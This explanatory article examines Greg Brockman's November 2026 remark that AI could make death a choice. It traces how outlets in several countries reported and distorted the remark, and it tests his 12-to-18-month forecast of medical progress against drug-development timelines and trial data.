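# Greg Brockman's remark that AI could make death a choice (November 2026)

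## What Brockman said on 4 November 2026

On 4 November 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI, said in an interview at a technology conference that death "becoming a choice" was possible. He gave no date for it. He also made a separate and much smaller prediction, that the next 12 to 18 months, up to about May 2028, would bring real progress in biology, health and the curing of diseases. A listener could accept that prediction and still reject the remark about death.

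Brockman founded OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, in 2015 with Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google. Before that, he was the third employee of the payments company Stripe and its chief technology officer, according to the technology publication The Information. In July 2026 he also took charge of the ChatGPT product business, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). So he spoke as the head of a software business, and his quoted words do not refer to a particular drug, experiment or laboratory.

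On Wednesday 4 November, Brockman answered questions on stage at WSJ Tech in Napa, California. The *Wall Street Journal* holds the conference for the technology industry.

### The quoted words

The wording in circulation comes from a short video clip that an account called Fireside Alpha posted on X the next day, with quotations typed above it. Neto (2026) reproduced that text in *E se a morte passasse a ser uma escolha?*, an article for the Portuguese technology site Pplware. The text consists of a one-sentence summary by the account and three separate quotations.

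In the first quotation, Brockman begins by calling biology "not something that's unique to just humans". His meaning is unclear, since biology is obviously not unique to humans. He may have been thinking of illness, as his next words are "we all suffer", or he may have been contrasting biology with some earlier subject. The sentence about death follows, and the quotation ends with "All of this is possible", without having mentioned AI.

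In the second quotation, Brockman concedes that cures have "become also a trope in this field", but he still expects "real delivery" and "significant strides" on biology, health and curing diseases "over the next 12 months, 18 months", meaning by November 2027 or May 2028. He names no disease or treatment and gives no measure for judging whether the strides were significant. Whether even this loose forecast is plausible depends largely on how long new treatments take to test.

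In the third quotation, Brockman cautions that "it's gonna take time to really deliver on the full impacts", which he attributes to "the nature of this field". (A field that is slow by nature sounds more like medicine than AI, though AI is presumably the field whose trope is curing diseases.) But he says it is "all possible and doable" because AI models are already solving problems that nobody had solved before, and that the task now is to apply them to biology and the life sciences.

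That last step, from the models' success on other problems to their likely success in biology, is the only argument in the clip. Brockman does not say which problems he means or why biological ones should be solvable in the same way. The argument is only as strong as the resemblance between the two, and a problem that a model can solve by reasoning alone differs from one that needs years of observation in living bodies. He also says "we need to apply it", which concedes that much of the application remains to be done.

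With the caveat, Brockman is predicting visible progress within 18 months and the full effects at some later time that he does not specify. A reader who sees only the first two quotations could easily think that the 18 months cover everything, including making death a choice, but nothing in the clip supports that reading.

### Two readings of the sentence about death

In the transcription, the key sentence is ungrammatical. It opens with "I think that we all suffer" and then begins a second clause, "that the question of even just thinking about death becoming a choice", whose subject has no verb. People speaking on stage often abandon a clause halfway and let the next sentence finish the thought. Here the next sentence is "All of this is possible", and the meaning depends on what "this" refers to.

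If Brockman was referring only to "death becoming a choice", he said that death may become optional. If he was referring to the whole phrase, including "the question of even just thinking about", he said only that it is now worth asking whether death might become a choice, which leaves open what medicine could ever do. *IA poderá ‘tornar a morte uma escolha’, prevê cofundador da OpenAI* (2026), from the Brazilian news site Jornal 24 Horas, translated the sentence in the weaker sense, although its headline took the stronger one.

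The grammar leans towards the weaker reading, because "question" is the main noun of the broken clause and people say "even just" when they are scaling a claim down. But people have thought about escaping death for as long as there have been myths, so on the weaker reading, taken literally, Brockman was saying something that was never in doubt. The remark would be worth making only with an added word such as "seriously", which he did not use.

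The third quotation, by contrast, favors the stronger reading, because "possible and doable" normally describes a project, not a question. This evidence counts only if "it's all possible" refers to the same things as "all of this is possible", and the two sentences may not have been close together in the interview. The stronger reading still seems more likely, and Fireside Alpha adopted it in the summary above the quotations, but the sentence is too garbled to justify much confidence.

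Even on the stronger reading, Brockman's claim was weaker than saying that AI *will* make death a choice. Someone could honestly call the change "possible" while putting the odds at one in a hundred or expecting it to take three centuries. "Doable" goes a little further, since it suggests that enough effort would succeed, but it doesn't indicate when either.

(In another setting "death becoming a choice" might describe assisted dying, where the law allows a patient to decide when to die. With talk of cures on either side of it, that is very unlikely to be what Brockman meant.)

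### What is missing from the clip

The transcription does not include the interviewer's question. If the interviewer asked whether AI could end death, Brockman may only have been agreeing with the interviewer's wording. The remark tells us more about his views if he was asked what he hoped AI would achieve, because then he brought up death himself.

Something relevant seems to have come earlier. "All of this" is an odd way to refer to a single item and would fit better at the end of a list. The "also" in "become also a trope" implies that another trope had already come up. If the second quotation directly followed the first, that other trope could be death becoming a choice, in which case Brockman was admitting that talk of defeating death is a cliché of his industry too. This is a guess, but the missing context could change the tone considerably.

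It is also unclear whether the three quotations are continuous. The separate quotation marks may show where someone cut the recording, or they may only break up a long passage for readers on a phone. If Brockman went straight from the forecast to "the full impacts", he probably meant the full impacts on disease, but if he had been talking about everything AI might do for human life, the caveat covers death as well. Jornal 24 Horas read the caveat in the wider sense and told its readers that immortality, or something near it, would still take some time.

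A full video or transcript of the interview would settle most of this, but is hard to find. For now, the exact wording and punctuation come from one account's transcription. Neto links to the *Journal*'s own report, whose web address contains the words "openai had rough first half of year before coding takeoff brockman says". This suggests that the newspaper, which hosted the interview, thought the news in it was about business.

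### The rest of the interview

Other business reporters made the same choice. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, reported from the Napa conference that business customers now bring in most of OpenAI's revenue and that Brockman believed the company would be ready in 2027 for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. A report on the Chinese portal Phoenix, 凤凰网's *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备* (2026), relayed both points from the news agency Reuters and placed them at the *Journal*'s technology conference on the same Wednesday.

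A third account, *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026), appeared in China as a brief item for the business news outlet Yicai. It doesn't name a venue, saying only that Brockman spoke publicly on 4 November, local time. It almost certainly describes the same interview, since the date and the statements about revenue and the listing match. It also reports Brockman's admission that the first half of 2026 had been very hard for the company, a point that appears in the web address of the *Journal*'s report.

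The hard half-year mainly concerned programming tools. OpenAI sells Codex, an AI agent that writes and edits software, and in the first months of 2026 it was losing business customers to its rival Anthropic. Capital Brief's *Tech stocks slide as report of OpenAI revenue miss rattles investors* summarises what the *Journal* had learned from people inside the company. OpenAI had missed its goal of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, its revenue target for that year, and several monthly revenue targets in 2026. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had told colleagues she worried that the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough.

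Sales then picked up, in the third quarter according to 吕, who connects the change with new products including the model GPT-5.6 Sol and a service called ChatGPT Work. Radar Digital's *OpenAI forecasts IPO in 2027 with corporate revenue on the rise* (2026), which draws on Reuters, gives Brockman's figures. Annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) grew by 70% from one quarter to the next, and revenue from business customers doubled. In April OpenAI had put the business share of revenue at more than 40% and expected it to reach half by December, a level it reached early.

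These numbers are consistent. If business customers accounted for a share *s* of revenue before the quarter, and their revenue doubled while the total grew by 70%, their new share was 2*s*/1.7, or about 1.18*s*. That is more than half if *s* was above 42.5%, which agrees well with the April figure. In that case, the remaining revenue, mostly from consumers, grew by less than 50% in the same quarter. Brockman did not give the exact business share.

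When the interviewer asked whether OpenAI could be ready for an IPO the following year, Brockman answered "I think so" but set no date. According to Radar Digital, Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing two months earlier, citing concerns about AI safety. Brockman also talked about the product he wants to build next, a single system that combines Codex with ChatGPT and carries out tasks on its own.

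According to Kitson, OpenAI was then negotiating a funding round of around $30 billion with SoftBank, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and other existing investors. Reuters reported that the round could value the company at more than $1.4 trillion. OpenAI hoped to close it before Anthropic went public, which Anthropic was aiming to do by the end of the year. The fundraising gave Brockman a reason to sound hopeful on stage about what AI will do. His forecast could still be right, but this motive is a reason to want evidence for it beyond his confidence.

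The business news was soon out of date. On 4 December, a month after Brockman presented that 70% quarter, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, wrote that the company's growth had reportedly stalled. The same day Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, reported on a memo in which Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding measure, which implies that money earned sooner counts for more than money earned later. The IPO was still planned for 2027.

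## How news outlets reported the remark

The business news from Napa and the remark about death reached readers through different sources. 凤凰网 published its item, based on Reuters, at 10:24 a.m. Beijing time on 5 November, and did not mention death. Fireside Alpha posted the clip on X about three hours later, at about 05:40 UTC (the evening of 4 November in Napa), according to the time encoded in the post's ID number. Over the next two days, news sites in several countries picked up the remark. Those whose sources can be identified worked from the clip, an American article about it, or both.

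That article is *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026), which Rob Thubron wrote for the technology site TechSpot on 5 November. Thubron quotes the forecast before the remark, reversing their order in the clip. He leaves out Brockman's opening sentence about biology and the whole third quotation, including the caveat about time. In this arrangement, "All of this is possible" comes last and seems to cover both the cures and the end of death. But Thubron embedded the clip, so a reader who plays it can hear the caveat.

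The headline is carefully worded, using "could" and applying the 18 months only to medical breakthroughs. Thubron is less careful in the article itself, where he describes Brockman as confident that AI will "one day cure all that ails us". Brockman spoke only of "curing of diseases" and never said all of them.

Thubron plainly doesn't believe Brockman's claim. The article opens with the label "WTF?!" and has the subheading "But don't hold your breath". Thubron ends by suggesting that such promises might distract people who are complaining about data centers.

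### Who drew on whom

Breitbart, a right-wing American news site, credits TechSpot and retells the story in a nearly neutral tone. Albert Żurek's *Prezes ChatGPT mówi o długowieczności. "Śmierć stanie się wyborem"* (2026), published on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, does not name TechSpot. It does link to Thubron's article, from the Polish word for "representative" in a sentence about others in the industry who share Brockman's hopes.

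The translation and headline of the version in Jornal 24 Horas are most likely the work of TecMundo, a Brazilian technology publication. A label at the foot of the page reads "Novidades do TecMundo | Estadão", and the links in the text lead to the website of the newspaper *Estadão*, mostly to its TecMundo section. The whole article also appears a second time at the bottom of the page, inside stray code brackets, which suggests that Jornal 24 Horas imported it automatically from a feed. The article ends with the line "Com informações de TechSpot" ("with information from TechSpot").

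The Brazilian article includes the sentence about biology and the caveat about time, neither of which Thubron quotes, so its writer must have consulted the clip as well.

Neto, writing for Pplware in Portugal, doesn't mention TechSpot, but the article's links show that the story came through it. When a reader clicks on an X post embedded in a web page, the address that opens can include the address of that page. Neto's link to a statement by Elon Musk includes the address of Thubron's article, and the link to a statement by the futurist Peter Diamandis includes the address of an older TechSpot article that Thubron had linked to. Pplware provided the full post and the link to the *Journal*, so its readers could check more than TechSpot's could.

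In the Colombian magazine Semana, *Brockman, presidente de OpenAI, sorprendió con declaración inesperada sobre la IA* (2026) attributes the remark to "la nota original" ("the original article") without identifying it, so the evidence for its source is weaker. TechSpot is the best guess, because Semana also puts the forecast first and its quotation of the remark starts and stops at the same words as Thubron's.

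By 5 November, the Polish site Telepolis.pl had also covered the story in *Już za momencik będziemy nieśmiertelni, czyli prezes OpenAI odleciał*, as had the Turkish site DonanımHaber in *OpenAI başkanından yapay zeka açıklaması*. Neither site's headline or summary names a source. They could have worked from TechSpot or directly from the clip.

As far as the links and credits show, the reports in English, Polish, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish all passed on the same short video. The number of reports is therefore not additional evidence of what Brockman said or that he is right. The articles do show how writers and editors framed an ambiguous sentence.

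| Outlet | Country | Date (November 2026) | Headline in English | Strength of the claim about death | "Take time" caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechSpot | United States | 5 | "OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice" (first half) | Could | Only in the embedded clip |
| Breitbart | United States | 5 to 7 | Death "will" become optional (in substance) | Will in the headline, might in the text | Unclear |
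| Telepolis.pl | Poland | By 5 | "In just a moment we'll be immortal, or OpenAI's president has lost it" | Will | Not in the headline or summary |
| DonanımHaber | Turkey | By 5 | "AI statement from OpenAI's president: Death will be an option" | Will in the headline, may in the summary | Not in the headline or summary |
| Spider's Web | Poland | 6 | "ChatGPT's president talks about longevity. 'Death will become a choice'" | Will | Not at all |
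| Jornal 24 Horas | Brazil | By 6 | "AI could 'make death a choice', predicts OpenAI co-founder" | Could | In the article's own prose |
| Semana | Colombia | 6 | "Brockman … surprised with unexpected statement about AI: 'Death could be a choice'" | Could | Not in the prose; the text of the embedded post breaks off before it |
| Neto (Pplware) | Portugal | 7 | "What if death became a choice? OpenAI's president made predictions" | Possible | Only in the embedded post |

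### From "possible" to "will"

Brockman's phrase "death becoming a choice" has no tense. Headlines normally need one, so each editor had to supply a verb. The only guidance in the clip is the next sentence, "All of this is possible". "Could" and "might" reflect that fairly, but "will" turns a possibility into a prediction.

Breitbart wrote that death "will" become optional in its headline, but "might" in the text. DonanımHaber did the same in Turkish, with "olacak" ("will be") in the headline and a verb form meaning "may become" in the summary below it. The weaker wording shows that somebody at each site had understood the remark as a possibility, yet both sites put the stronger wording in the headline, which is all that many people will have read. Lack of space can't be the reason, at least in English, because "may" is shorter than "will".

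Żurek's headline for Spider's Web goes further by putting "death will become a choice" in quotation marks, which present it as Brockman's own wording. The article repeats the phrase in quotation marks, but after a verb meaning that Brockman "gives to understand" something, which indicates that the prediction is the writer's inference. A Polish reader can't tell this from the headline, and the article contains no clip to check the wording against.

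Like Żurek, Semana and the Brazilian outlet quoted words that are not in the clip. Semana's headline put the paraphrase "La muerte podría ser una elección" ("Death could be a choice") in quotation marks, and the Brazilian headline did the same with "make death a choice". This is also poor practice, but it does much less harm because both headlines kept the "could".

### Cures for every disease

Telepolis.pl changed Brockman's forecast about disease more than his remark about death. According to its summary, he claims that AI will invent a cure for all diseases in about 18 months. In the clip, he expects "significant strides" on "curing of diseases", not a cure for every disease.

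Telepolis exaggerated both claims but kept them apart in time, saying eternal life would come only later ("z czasem", "with time"). Except for a joke in its headline, it avoided the common mistake of promising the end of death within 18 months.

The "all" may come from Thubron. His article describes AI one day curing "all that ails us", and the next paragraph describes huge medical advances arriving within a year and a half. A hurried reader who joined the two would get exactly what Telepolis printed. Żurek, who certainly had Thubron's article, likewise describes Brockman as convinced that AI is the answer to all the world's problems and diseases. This explanation is a guess in the case of Telepolis, and the exaggeration may have been deliberate, since the last word of its headline, "odleciał" (literally "flew away"), is slang for losing touch with reality.

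Even if Telepolis meant the change as mockery, it can mislead readers about whether the forecast came true. By May 2028, AI might have contributed to a real advance against one or two diseases, and Brockman could then reasonably say that his forecast had come true. Readers who remember Telepolis's version would see that every other disease remained and conclude that he had been wrong.

Brockman said that "we need to apply" the models to biology, but the Brazilian outlet Jornal 24 Horas reported that several AI models were already working on the cures and that results might be known soon.

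### Semana's translation

Semana's Spanish quotation reads "incluso el mero hecho de pensar en la muerte se convierte en una elección", or "even the mere fact of thinking about death becomes a choice". In this version, people choose whether to think about death rather than whether to die.

The English phrase "thinking about death becoming a choice" is easy to misread. It can mean that people are thinking about death becoming a choice, or that thinking about death becomes a choice. The first reading is much more likely, because Brockman was talking about biology and cures, and nothing else in the clip concerns people's state of mind. Semana's translator chose the second, which makes some sense, because someone who expected to stay healthy for centuries could perhaps put death out of mind.

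Semana then contradicts itself by describing death as the choice in its headline. A Colombian reader who noticed would have had trouble finding out which version was right, because the text of the embedded post breaks off at "I think that we all…", just before the disputed words.

Semana called the statement unexpected in its headline and introduced it in a subheading as "the comment that caught people's attention". But it was more careful than most outlets about timing. It opened by separating what AI might change in medicine in the short term from what it might change "más adelante" ("later on") in how humanity relates to death. Jornal 24 Horas also kept the two apart, placing immortality later than the other benefits. These two articles showed most clearly that Brockman had made two claims of very different size, although one of them mistranslated the larger claim.

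### The charge of self-interest

Thubron's main objection was about Brockman's motive. He wrote that Brockman, as OpenAI's president, is "always going to laud AI" as something that might let people live forever. Neto repeated the point more mildly in Pplware, describing it as a tendency that comes with the job. Żurek wrote more broadly that the heads of big technology companies tend to exaggerate.

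The motive is real and may have been stronger than usual that week. According to JRJ's *OpenAI总裁确认2027年上市* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, OpenAI had already cut its funding round target to $20 billion, from the $30 billion that Kitson reported, because some investors had reduced their commitments. The timing of the forecast is also convenient, because the IPO is planned for 2027 and the first public shareholders would probably have to buy before anyone could tell whether Brockman was right.

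What does this imply about the claims themselves? Let *T* mean that a claim is true and *S* that the speaker makes it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

$$\frac{P(T\mid S)}{P(\text{not }T\mid S)}=\frac{P(S\mid T)}{P(S\mid \text{not }T)}\times\frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not }T)}$$

The first fraction on the right measures how strongly the speaker's statement supports the claim. Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 5% chance of being true before hearing it from Brockman. If he would make it 90% of the time when it was true and 30% of the time when it was false, the fraction is 3 and the listener should raise the estimate to about 14%. If his job would lead him to make it 90% of the time in either case, the fraction is 1 and the estimate should stay at 5%.

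So self-interest can make Brockman's remark useless as evidence, but it cannot make the claim less likely than it was before he spoke. For that, he would have to be more likely to say such things when they are false than when they are true, and neither Thubron nor Neto gives any reason to think so. Thubron's "always", taken literally, describes the case where the fraction is exactly 1, in which a reader should ignore Brockman's remark and look at the biology.

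Brockman's forecast deserves more attention than his remark because he sees OpenAI's research before outsiders do. An honest opinion from him about the next 18 months would be useful. He has no comparable advantage in judging whether medicine could ever make death optional, so his confidence about that would be weak evidence even if he had nothing to sell.

"Always" is also too strong. In the clip, Brockman called cures a trope and added the caveat about time. He also stressed in an interview on the podcast *No Priors* that new drugs still have to go through safety assessment and clinical trials, as 凤凰网's *布罗克曼称AI可帮患者匹配医学研究，但新药上市仍须临床试验* (2026) reported on 5 November. These statements are at least mildly against his interest. Small concessions do make a sales pitch more believable, but dismissing them for that reason would make the charge impossible to disprove. Thubron and Neto both left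 out of their own prose the warning about time, which is the part of the clip that least fits their objection.

Sam Altman, who runs the same company as Brockman and was raising the same money, was a good deal more modest about curing diseases. On 22 October, thirteen days before Brockman's interview, EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years* (2026) reported that Altman hoped AI would identify a candidate treatment for one major disease within the next couple of years. He called this an early step, with testing and a review by the US drug regulator still to come. Brockman promised "real delivery" on curing diseases within 18 months. Both men had the same financial motive, so that motive alone does not explain how much each of them promised.

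A week after the Brockman article, TechSpot made a similar charge of self-interest against OpenAI's main rival. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) describes a "wild prediction" by Anthropic's chief executive in a video for the company's share offering. The financial interest is more obvious in this case, because a company makes such a video to attract investors. But if the charge applies to the head of every AI company, it can't help a reader decide which of their predictions to believe.

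Thubron's better argument, which he gives only half a sentence, is that people have been promising huge breakthroughs in the next 12 to 18 months since ChatGPT launched. Żurek makes a similar point, adding that ordinary people have so far mainly seen a flood of AI-generated material online and the effect of data centers' demand for memory on electronics prices. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so two full 18-month periods and most of a third have passed. If people in Brockman's position made this forecast each time and it failed each time, that would be evidence against the forecast itself and not just against Brockman. But Thubron gives no examples, and the argument doesn't apply to the remark about death, which had no deadline.

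## The forecast of medical results within 12 to 18 months

The 12 to 18 months in Brockman's forecast end between November 2027 and May 2028, but he is much less specific about what he expects by then. "Significant strides" on biology, health and curing diseases could mean a laboratory finding, a good result in a clinical trial (a test of a treatment in people), a newly approved drug, or more patients getting the right diagnosis. Some of these take weeks and others more than a decade, so anyone checking the forecast has to decide beforehand what "significant strides" means.

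| Kind of result | What to look for by May 2028 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory finding | A published result that other laboratories have repeated, with an account of what the AI contributed | Most findings never lead to a treatment |
| Trial result | Patients on the drug did better than a control group, on a measure the researchers chose in advance | Small early trials often mislead |
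| Approved drug | A decision by a national regulator | The discovery behind it will be many years old |
| Cure | Patients who stay well after treatment stops | Confirmation can take years |
| Better diagnosis | A trial comparing care with and without the AI | Heavy use of a product is not evidence of better health |

"Curing" is the hardest part of the forecast to check. Doctors can test for hepatitis C 12 weeks after treatment and count the patient as cured if the virus is gone. With many cancers, they watch for a relapse for five years or more. A cancer patient who received a perfect new drug on the day Brockman spoke would still be in the second year of follow-up in May 2028.

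Medicine also makes significant strides without AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may go on sale, approves around 50 new drugs in a typical year. In late 2023 it approved the first treatment based on the gene-editing method CRISPR, for sickle cell disease, as OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026) recounts. An 18-month period with no important advance would be unusual. So the forecast is only interesting if Brockman meant that AI would bring about the advances, as he presumably did, and a fair check requires estimating what would have happened without it.

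### From mathematics to biology

Brockman's only argument in the clip rests on AI models' solutions to previously unsolved problems. He had been more specific two months earlier, on a podcast recorded the day OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. OpenAI's model proved that a smooth flow obeying these equations can break down, with some quantity growing without limit. Whether this could happen was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

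The host asked whether this would help to cure cancer or book a flight. Brockman replied that with this level of assistance, defeating diseases and developing new drugs are increasingly within reach, according to 张's Chinese transcript, *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman：AI已能生成新知识，智能体采用曲线“垂直上升”*. Altman also linked AI to medical advances in October. EconoTimes reported that he based his hope for a candidate treatment on AI's progress in hard mathematics and expected similar methods to work in biology, materials science and energy.

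A model that finds a proof mathematicians had failed to find for decades can evidently reason correctly through many steps, and that ability is probably of some use to biologists. But medicine mostly lacks two things that help a great deal in mathematics.

One advantage mathematics has over medicine is that answers can be checked quickly and cheaply. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, often within hours, so a model can fail thousands of times on the way to a correct answer. Medical researchers have to test a proposed treatment in cells, then in animals, then in people. Each failure takes months or years, and a late one can injure patients.

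Missing information also limits what AI can do in biology. A model can, in principle, work out from the equations alone whether a fluid can break down. But whether a molecule damages the liver depends on facts about livers that perhaps nobody has measured, and a model can't get those facts by reasoning.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products until July 2026, when she stepped down because of a chronic illness, made this point in August. She believes that AI will eventually cure every disease but that smarter models alone won't manage it, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前二号人物：AI将治愈所有疾病 但仅靠模型不行* (2026). The bottleneck, in her view, is having the right biological data about a given disease. She expects the first great progress in cancer, where decades of investment have produced rich datasets on genes, tissue samples, scans and patient outcomes. For complicated chronic diseases, she wrote, nothing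 comparable exists yet. (Simo is also a co-founder of a biomedical company, ChronicleBio, so she may have a commercial interest in this argument.)

If Simo is right, the strides Brockman predicts are most likely to come in cancer. Cancer cures are among the slowest to confirm, which would make his deadline harder to meet.

Simo was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had written that promising to cure cancer now strikes people as a cliché, and most of them as a con, and that actually curing it would work instead. Brockman's concession in November that cures had become a "trope" is very similar, but unlike Amodei, he said when to expect results.

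Some problems in biology do resemble mathematics. One is predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape, because researchers can check the prediction against shapes that other scientists have measured. AlphaFold 2, a system from Google's AI company DeepMind, made a significant stride in biology by solving this 50-year-old problem in 2020, and DeepMind then released more than 200 million predicted structures. OpenAI cites a 2025 study in which researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental protein structures at rates 45 to 49% higher than comparable colleagues.

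AlphaFold has not yet led to a significant stride in curing diseases. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs uses AlphaFold's successors to design drugs, but in January 2026, about five years after AlphaFold's breakthrough, it still had no drug in clinical trials, Fortune (2026) reported. Its president, Max Jaderberg, called the work "humbling when rubber meets the road". This is only one case, and today's models are much more capable than AlphaFold was outside its specialty. Still, AlphaFold is the closest precedent for the step Brockman is taking from biology to medicine, and it supports only the "biology" part of his forecast.

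A more optimistic view is that AI will make most experiments unnecessary by predicting their results. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory in the United States, takes this view in an OpenAI interview covered by 张 in *OpenAI访谈科学家：AI时代好奇心和实验精神是真正重要的事*. He says GPT-5.5 Pro recently predicted the outcome of a very complex experiment with complete accuracy. He expects trials that now last five to ten years to take five to ten days once AI can simulate a patient's genes, proteins and immune system and test the drug on the simulation.

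One successful prediction, reported by an enthusiastic user, is weak evidence that simulated patients could replace clinical trials. Unutmaz himself says that all the computing power in the world today could not simulate a biological system, so this shortcut would come well after Brockman's 12 to 18 months. The simulations would also have to be tested against real patients, and regulators would want a long record of correct predictions before accepting them in place of trials.

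### From a molecule to a medicine

A new drug usually begins with a target, most often a protein involved in the disease. Researchers look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve it, and test it in cells and animals. If it seems safe enough, trials in people begin. In Phase I, researchers give the drug to a small group, mainly to learn which doses are safe. In Phase II, they look for signs that it works in patients. In Phase III, they compare it with a placebo or the standard treatment in a larger group. The regulator then reviews the evidence.

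In April 2026, seven months before its president made the forecast, OpenAI published figures on how long drug development usually takes. Clinical development of an innovative drug takes a median of 8.3 years, and the whole path from research to approval takes 12 to 15 years. Only 7.9% of drugs that enter Phase I are approved. Trials took an average of 83.1 months in 2008–2013 and 89.8 months in 2014–2018. The FDA's review has shortened from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, so speeding it up further can't save much more time.

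These figures limit what faster discovery can do. Let *f* be the share of the total time that goes to discovery and other work before trials, and suppose AI makes that part *s* times faster. The whole path then becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when one part of it is sped up. If trials take about 8.3 of the 12 to 15 years, *f*, the share of time spent before trials, is between 0.31 and 0.45. Even if AI did everything before the trials instantly, the whole path would be only 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast.

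Fiona Marshall, who heads biomedical research at the drug company Novartis, made a similar point to Fortune. She suggested that AI could eventually cut the average discovery time by five years, which is most of the time that could be saved, but that no algorithm can remove the need for safety trials in people.

Clinical trials are slow because bodies need time to process a drug and develop side effects, and because researchers have to recruit patients and then follow them, according to Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. Patients also differ in age, genes, diet and previous treatment. A drug that looks promising on a computer may work only in a narrow group of patients or be impossible to manufacture reliably, according to *AI in Medicine* (2026) from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law center at Harvard.

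AI can help with some of this. Brockman has talked about using ChatGPT's health service to recruit people for trials, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI总裁：我们要做全球最好的AI医疗平台*. In December 2025 the FDA accepted its first AI tool for use in drug development, AIM-NASH, which assesses liver disease in trial patients. OpenAI cites one estimate that AI tools could shorten the clinical phases by more than 20%. Taking 20% off 8.3 years would save about 20 months, which would be a real gain for patients but would still leave more than six and a half years.

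If an AI model finds something promising in November 2026, the month of Brockman's interview, Insilico Medicine is a good benchmark for how far that finding could get by May 2028. Insilico, which builds its drug research around AI, reported taking 18 months to identify a target for a lung disease and choose a candidate molecule. It later brought an AI-designed drug into Phase I in under 30 months.

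At Insilico's pace, a team that started looking for a target in November 2026 would choose its candidate in May 2028, just as the window closed, and would not have treated anybody. A team that already had a finished candidate in November 2026 would need roughly another year for animal safety tests and manufacturing. It could give the first volunteer a dose around November 2027, and by May 2028 it would be six months into Phase I. (Exscientia, a rival of Insilico, took under 12 months to get the first AI-designed molecule into human trials, so its record leads to about the same date.)

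At that point the second team might know that its drug was safe in a few dozen people, but it would not yet know whether the drug worked. If the trials took the median 8.3 years, approval would come in early 2036, and the chance of approval would be about 8%. With the 20% time saving, approval would come in mid-2034.

There are other obstacles besides time. In Works in Progress' *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines*, Jacob Trefethen argues in conversation with Saloni Dattani that most of the bottlenecks lie outside discovery, the stage where AI might help. Asimov Press gives the example of osteoporosis. Researchers have good laboratory models of the disease, but the expense of trials still deters companies from investing, especially because studying a chronic disease takes so many patients.

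The history of drug research is a reason for caution about Brockman's step. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950. Researchers call this Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips. The decline happened even though research tools improved enormously. According to OpenAI, one important method of making new molecules became 800 times better over the same period, and DNA sequencing became a billion times better.

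OpenAI expects AI to be different from the older tools, mainly because it can connect specialties whose researchers no longer understand one another. AI could also help predict which molecules will work in people. The older tools gave researchers many more molecules to test but no way to identify the ones that would work. If AI can identify them, fewer trials will fail, and that would matter more than finding molecules faster.

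### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

So far there is little sign that AI can predict which drugs will work in patients. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials. According to Dubach's summary, 80 to 90% of these drugs succeeded in Phase I, against a historical average of 40 to 65%. In Phase II, where researchers first learn whether a drug treats the disease, about 40% succeeded, roughly the same as for other drugs. AI seems to be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates and absorbs well, but that is a different skill from predicting which molecules will treat a disease.

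The Phase I improvement is still useful. If the Phase I success rate rose from 52%, the middle of the historical range, to 85%, and nothing else changed, the share of drugs that go from Phase I to approval would rise from 7.9% to about 13%.

Both rates are based on few drugs. AI-focused companies and their partners had brought 75 molecules into human trials by late 2023, and 67 were still in trials then. Drugs that had finished Phase II by 2024 also came from software much weaker than the models Brockman was talking about, so the rates don't rule out that a 2026 model chooses molecules far better. But nobody will know by May 2028, because molecules designed by 2026 models will barely have entered Phase I.

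The best-known result in patients comes from Insilico's drug rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a 12-week trial that randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules. The amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98 ml in the group on the highest once-daily dose and fell by an average of 20 ml in the placebo group.

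Untreated patients normally get worse, so a rise is encouraging. But each group had only 17 or 18 people, and the results were very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval ran from a gain of 11 ml to a gain of 186 ml in the high-dose group, and from a loss of 116 ml to a gain of 76 ml on placebo. The trial was designed mainly to test safety, and it lasted only 12 weeks, while the disease lasts for years. A larger and longer trial would have to confirm the benefit, and even then rentosertib would treat the disease without curing it.

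According to OpenAI, no drug that AI had discovered or designed had completed Phase III by the middle of 2025. In December 2025 the Japanese company Takeda reported that its psoriasis pill zasocitinib had succeeded in two Phase III trials. It is arguable whether zasocitinib counts as an AI-discovered drug, because scientists at the biotech company Nimbus found the molecule with software that combines physics simulation and machine learning, years before anyone was using chatbots for research.

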